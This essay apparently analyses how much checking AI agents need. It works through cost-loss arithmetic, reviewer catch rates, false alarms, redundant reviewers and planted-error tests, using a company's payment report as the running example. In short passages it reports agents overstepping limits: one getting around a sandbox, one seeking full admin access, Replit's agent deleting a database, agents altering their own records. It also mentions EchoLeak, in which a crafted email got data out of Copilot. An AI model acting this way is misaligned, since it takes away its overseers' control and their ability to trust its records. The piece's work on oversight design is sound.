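The argument for checking better agents more is that people give them more to do. Suppose the training company's first agent answers 50 emails a day and gets 4% wrong, or two replies. A better agent gets only 1% wrong, so the company lets it answer all 200, which still produces two wrong replies a day. If the company also lets the new agent pay refunds and change bookings, each mistake can do more damage.

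Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite a 2025 paper in which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as people hand over control. In a 2026 paper with Ghosh and Passi, Mitchell adds that testing can't replace supervision. Builders design agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, so testers can't list every sequence of actions in advance, and thorough testing costs more than most deployers can afford.

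Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless an agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited, and it reliably pursues what people want. Feng and colleagues also think that careful development may be justified in a closed environment. These exceptions leave room for harmless agents that a complete ban would rule out, such as one that runs experiments inside a simulation. An agent that emails customers does not work in a closed environment. By Feng and colleagues' definition, it would be fully autonomous if the staff could only read its log and switch it off. A company could set up something close to that today, so the argument against full autonomy applies to ordinary office software as well as future systems.

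Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate an agent's capability from its reach, meaning what it is allowed to do. If the training company replaces its model with a better one and changes nothing else, errors should become rarer and some checks may be wasteful. If the company also lets the agent handle refunds and bookings because the model is better, it needs new checks for those tasks. People who say that capable agents need less oversight are mostly thinking of the first case, and their opponents of the second.

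Two problems remain even if the company keeps the agent's permissions the same. Passi and Singh point out that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people may stop checking it, as with chat assistants. A more capable agent may also be better at getting around its restrictions, as OpenAI's long-running model was. The company should therefore test whether the old restrictions still hold before it lets a new model answer the nursery.

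## How much checking does a task need?

The schemes for matching oversight to capability leave the threshold for checking open, but a manager can work one out if she can estimate four numbers. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, d the probability that a check catches a harmful action, L the loss if the action goes through, and c the cost of one check. A check prevents a loss only when the action is harmful and the reviewer notices, so on average it saves p × d × L. Ignoring false alarms, checking pays when:

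p × d × L > c

Suppose one refund in a hundred is wrong, a wrong refund costs £80, and a clerk catches half of the wrong ones. Each check then prevents an average loss of 40p. If the clerk costs £15 an hour, or 25p a minute, a check is worth doing only when it takes less than 96 seconds.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this rule the standard cost-loss model and traces it to a 1977 paper by the meteorologist Murphy. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar's rule uses the error rate after review instead of a catch rate, so it can also count mistakes that the reviewer introduces.

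### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a week, one in a thousand is harmful, each harmful action costs $10,000, and each human check costs $0.50. These numbers are illustrative, but the catch rates below come from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

| Who checks | Expected weekly loss | Weekly cost of human review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $5,000 | $0 |
| A person (catches 13.6%) | $4,320 | $250 |
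| An automated reviewer (catches 89%) | About $550 | $0 |
| Both | About $522 | $250 |

If nobody else is checking, the human review saves more than it costs: each check costs $0.50 and saves $1.36 on average. But the reviewer misses six out of seven harmful actions, so most of the risk remains, and a company that uses this review still shouldn't call the agent safe.

An average can also hide which actions are worth checking. Suppose 450 of the 500 actions are harmless file searches, and the other 50 are payments with a 1% chance of being harmful. The average chance of harm is still one in a thousand. If the reviewer checks only the payments, she prevents the same $680 of losses for $25 instead of $250, and she may catch more because she has less to read. It therefore makes sense to apply the rule to each type of action separately.

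### The cost of false alarms

A reviewer who blocks a harmless action also costs the company something. If f is the share of harmless actions she wrongly stops and F is the cost of each false alarm, checking pays when:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F

This extra term can determine how strict a check should be. The second stage of auto mode's classifier reduces false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%. But in Anthropic's test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the full classifier missed 17%, while the first stage alone missed 6.6%.

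In the worked example, using the first stage alone would leave an expected loss of $330 a week and raise about 42 false alarms. The full version would leave an expected loss of $850 and raise two. If each false alarm wastes $5 of somebody's time, the first stage alone is cheaper overall, at about $542 against $860. The full version becomes cheaper when a false alarm costs more than about $13. Anthropic says a false alarm usually leads only to a retry, because the agent finds another way to continue. But if people have to deal with the alarms and start to dismiss them, d falls as well.

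### Why a second reviewer may add little

In the worked example, a human reviewer costs $250 a week. She would save $680 working alone, but adding her to the automated reviewer saves only about $28.

In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed, so 110 of the 1,053 commands (10.4%) got past both. If people's errors had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116, and 9.5% of all commands (86.4% of 11.0%) would have got past both. Even that would have saved only $75 a week in the example, so shared errors are only part of the explanation. The automated reviewer also left little to catch, and people caught little overall.

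The d in the rule should therefore be the share of harmful actions that only the new reviewer catches. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no separate specification can only check an agent's code against the code itself, so it may add little. A reviewer of payments has the same problem if she sees the agent's report but not the purchase orders.

The evidence is mixed on whether a second AI reviewer adds much to the first. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with errors planted in astrophysics papers. The correlations between what six AI systems caught ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, so the systems found noticeably different errors, and a second one could have helped. But *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that three AI reviewers of the same paper tended to raise much the same criticisms. A company therefore has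 to measure how much its own checks overlap.

Checkers also influence each other. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of people who inspect images in turn, reports that people are more likely to reduce their effort when their partner performs well. Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk medicines, but *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that this leads to fewer errors than a single check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a record of a double-check doesn't show that the second nurse checked independently, because she may only have confirmed what the first nurse told her.

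A second reviewer is more useful if she also sees cases that the first didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for American food benefits. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could have detected, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if people reviewed just the flagged cases, compared with 25 if ordinary review continued as well. The difference arises because people who see only flagged cases can't find errors the AI missed. The results depend on assumed error and correction rates.

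Another way is to give her fewer cases. If all the harmful actions in the worked example are among the 50 payments, reviewing only those payments a second time costs $25 and saves $28, so the second review becomes barely worthwhile.

### Where the rule fails

The rule needs a value for p, which companies rarely know. A short run without errors proves little. Lonkar calculates that a company needs about 2,995 cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. In the worked example, collecting that many cases would take six weeks, during which someone who never misses an error would have to check every action. Similar cases count for less, so a hundred invoices in one supplier's format may be weak evidence about the error rate on another supplier's invoices.

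*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) studies a similar problem for drafts written by AI. If an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten hours to deal with when missed, checking is no longer worth the time once the error rate falls to about 0.85%. A company would need 352 consecutive clean drafts to show that its error rate was that low. Until the rate falls that far, in this model, a worker who checks the right amount works faster with a better AI but lets errors through at the same rate.

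Underestimating the error rate is also worse than overestimating it. In one of Lijo's examples, a worker who underestimates it by a factor of ten loses almost five times as much as one who overestimates it by the same factor. In an experiment Lijo ran, an AI reviewer checked briefs with nine figures each. When the instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment used one AI model and no people, but a manager who is unsure of the error rate should probably still assume the higher value.

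The size of the loss can be an even bigger problem. The rule treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to losing $100, even if the larger loss would bankrupt the company. It also ignores who bears the loss. The training company's wrong reply to the nursery could lead to a child being hurt, and no sensible manager would put a price on that harm to compare it with the cost of a phone call. Lonkar suggests setting a maximum error rate for each critical item, such as the amount of a payment, so that good results elsewhere can't offset errors in that item. If even one failure would be unacceptable, removing the agent's permission to take the action is better than relying on a reviewer.

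A deliberate attacker makes both p and d unreliable. If a company reviews every invoice above £1,000, a fraudster can send one for £990. He can also try different wordings until one gets past the automated reviewer. A catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to how often a reviewer will catch him.

Reviewers' catch rates also fall as they check more. In the worked example, a check is worth $1.70 at the 17% catch rate that Anthropic's testers achieved early in a session, but only $0.50, the same as its cost, at their later rate of 5%. The cost can also rise because other work waits while someone reviews, as *Queue & AI* (2026) points out. If a reviewer has time for only 20 cases, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) recommends choosing the 20 with the largest expected savings.

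Finally, the simple rule treats each action separately, so under it a company whose actions all carry the same risk should check all of them or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model in which one unchecked mistake can spread through later actions, as when the bookings agent cancels the wrong course and other agents act on the cancellation. Checking only some actions can then cost the least. When the expected harm per action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the lowest-cost choice in the model is to review about a fifth of actions, though the exact share depends on assumptions about how quickly errors spread.

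### One payment report, four generations

Suppose the training company prepares a monthly report on what it owes its suppliers. The report lists 120 invoices with their amounts, due dates and bank accounts. This month there are three problems. The bandage supplier has sent the same invoice twice under different numbers, a venue has agreed to a later payment date, and a fraudster has emailed the company "new bank details" for its caterer.

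With a chat assistant, the accounts clerk pastes in the invoice details and asks for a table. She needs the original invoices and the total from the accounting software to check that the assistant hasn't dropped a line or changed a figure. A matching total won't reveal the duplicate if both invoices are in the accounts. To find it, she needs the delivery notes, which show that the bandages arrived only once. The finance manager then makes the payments herself, so she has a chance to notice the duplicate too.

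A retrieval tool can also search the company's contracts and cite a clause for each due date. The clerk can check each date against its clause, but if the search missed the venue's new agreement, the link will lead to the old contract, which has the wrong due date. The person who negotiated the new agreement is more likely to notice this, but she needs to see the date of each contract and a list of later changes.

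An assistant connected to the company's mail and files can collect the invoices and draft the report on its own. It may also find the fraudster's email and put the new bank account in the report. Following the link to the email won't help the clerk detect the fraud, because the email does contain those details. She has to phone the caterer on the number already in the supplier records. The IT administrator also has to check which mailboxes and folders the assistant can read, and the finance manager has to decide who may see the report.

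Because the clerk no longer handles every invoice, she also needs evidence for each figure. Lonkar recommends showing the reviewer the value, the part of the document it came from, any conversion the software made and the results of automatic checks. The clerk could then see that the software had read a credit note as a bill because it ignored the brackets around the amount. Lonkar warns that figures can add up by coincidence, so a correct total doesn't replace this evidence. (The proposal is theoretical and Lonkar hasn't tested it with reviewers.)

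An agent can prepare the report, update the accounts and pay the suppliers. The finance manager has to decide beforehand which suppliers it may pay and how much it may spend in a month. Ordinary software can compare invoices with delivery notes, and suppliers' bank details with last month's. The bank can hold any payment to a changed account until a second person releases it. That person needs to see the old and new account numbers and a record of the phone call to the supplier about the change. Afterwards, the clerk compares the accounts with the bank statement, because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake. If something goes wrong halfway through, the finance manager needs a list from the bank of the payments already made and the authority to stop the rest.

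The rule shows which suppliers to phone. Suppose one in fifty changes of bank details is fraudulent, the average invoice is £2,000, and a call costs £3 and catches 90% of frauds. A call about a changed account saves £36 on average, before the cost of the call. If the chance of fraud is one in 100,000 when the account hasn't changed, a call saves less than 2p. With three changed accounts this month, the clerk should make three calls rather than 120.

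### What a general framework must cover

Most of what the finance manager needs to know applies to any task. A general framework should cover at least ten things, each of which would have caught a past failure or made it less likely:

| What to establish | A failure that shows why |
|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | An agent at Anthropic had to set up read-only billing access, but tried to grant full administrative control |
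| Whether people can undo its actions | Another agent there tried to stop software across about 2,000 units of a computing system and would have destroyed hundreds of chips' worth of unfinished AI training |
| How easily someone can check the work | An agent used one fruit fly to represent a whole group and got nearly the right answer |
| How reliable it is on this particular task | Consultants relied on GPT-4 for a business problem that it couldn't solve |
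| Whether it reads text from outsiders | The EchoLeak flaw let an outsider extract data from Copilot by sending an email |
| The reviewer's catch rate and workload | Testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts |
| Who can stop it, and how | Replit's agent deleted a database during a code freeze that existed only in the conversation |
| Which errors the checks share | A lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real |
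| What records the agent can't alter | Agents in the Hugging Face incident changed parts of their own records |
| When to assess it again | OpenAI's long-running model got around a sandbox that had stopped earlier models |

(Auto mode blocked both of the actions at Anthropic before they did any damage.)

The first two items determine how large L can get. Reliability and outside text affect p, while ease of checking affects both c and d. How much a reviewer adds depends on her catch rate and on which errors both she and the other checks miss. The last two items help a company notice when its estimates were wrong or are out of date.

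GitLab, which sells software for developers, recommends a simpler approach that could be a good start. The approach sorts the steps of a workflow by stakes and reversibility, and gives agents the steps that are easy to check and undo. For each of those steps, somebody writes down when the agent should stop and return control to a person. One named person is accountable for the whole workflow, and she also needs a working way to stop the agent.

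GitLab suggests reviewing this division of work at set intervals, such as every quarter. A new model, permission or data source should also trigger a review, as should a serious incident or a sudden increase in volume, because a change made the day after a scheduled review would otherwise go unassessed until the next one. Regular tests are still necessary because controls can fail even when nobody has knowingly changed anything, as Microsoft's rule for confidential emails did.

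How easy a task is to check depends as much on the evidence available to the checker as on the task itself. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a command that clears out temporary files before rebuilding a program. It deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code in another, and nobody can tell which will happen by reading the command. Their system runs each command in a sandbox first, shows an AI approver what happened, and restores the earlier state if the approver refuses.

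In one test, the harm was hidden inside a tool that the command used. With this system, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% with six existing systems. The researchers built the system and extended the test themselves, so an independent repeat would be useful. The method can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox. For example, it could show a finance manager how a payment run would change the accounts, but it couldn't retrieve the money once the payments were sent.

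Zhu and Cai propose a principle they call justified delegation, under which an organisation should give an agent wider powers only when it has evidence that the agent stays within its authority and that people can detect its failures and recover from them. They recommend that each permission name the resource, the allowed operation, any limit on its value and an expiry date. "Pay approved suppliers up to £20,000 from this account until Friday" is much easier to enforce than "handle the invoices". Zhu and Cai also conclude that a more capable agent may deserve less authority than a simpler one if its work is harder to verify. That is right for a payment agent, because being able to handle complicated contracts doesn't make its mistakes easier to spot.

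### Testing oversight with planted errors

Catch rates are the hardest of these numbers to guess, but a company that plants errors to test its reviewers' alertness can also use them to estimate d. Zhu and Cai call for experiments on whether people detect planted errors and how their performance changes with fatigue and the number of agents they supervise. For the payment report, someone other than the clerk could add 20 false entries over several months, such as a duplicate invoice with a new number or a bank account number with two digits swapped. The payment system must hold these entries even if the clerk approves them.

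Each false entry should have a harmless counterpart, because otherwise a clerk who rejects everything would get a perfect score. For example, a duplicate bandage invoice could be paired with two genuine orders for the same amount. Wu, Chen and colleagues used 102 pairs of commands and found that approvers that read only the text blocked dangerous commands and their safe counterparts alike. The researchers' own system blocked 1.0% of the safe commands.

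Lonkar recommends counting four outcomes: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes something that was right, or refers an unclear case to someone else. The last shouldn't count as a failure, since asking about an unreadable invoice is better than guessing. It also helps to record how long each review took, because a clerk may catch every error by spending more time than the company can spare on ordinary days.

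The results of a small test are imprecise. If the clerk catches 14 of the 20 errors, her catch rate in the test is 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) calculates that 40 cases without a disagreement are still consistent with a disagreement rate of about 7%. By the same arithmetic, a clerk who catches all 40 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of about 7%. Errors planted in the same document may also be easy or hard to find for the same reason, so they provide less information than the same number of errors in separate documents.

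The company should plant errors at different times, including at the end of a long batch, and give the same ones to the automated reviewer. It could then count how many get past both the clerk and the reviewer, which it can't work out from their separate catch rates. The result may still be too optimistic, because planted errors are usually more common than real ones, and finding a few may make the clerk more alert than usual.

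The test should cover stopping the agent and recovering from errors as well as detecting them. The finance manager could halt a practice payment run partway through, then try to work out from the records which suppliers would already have been paid. If she can't, the company should fix that before it lets the agent handle real money. If the clerk keeps missing swapped digits, a simple program can compare the account numbers for her, since telling her to concentrate probably won't help much.
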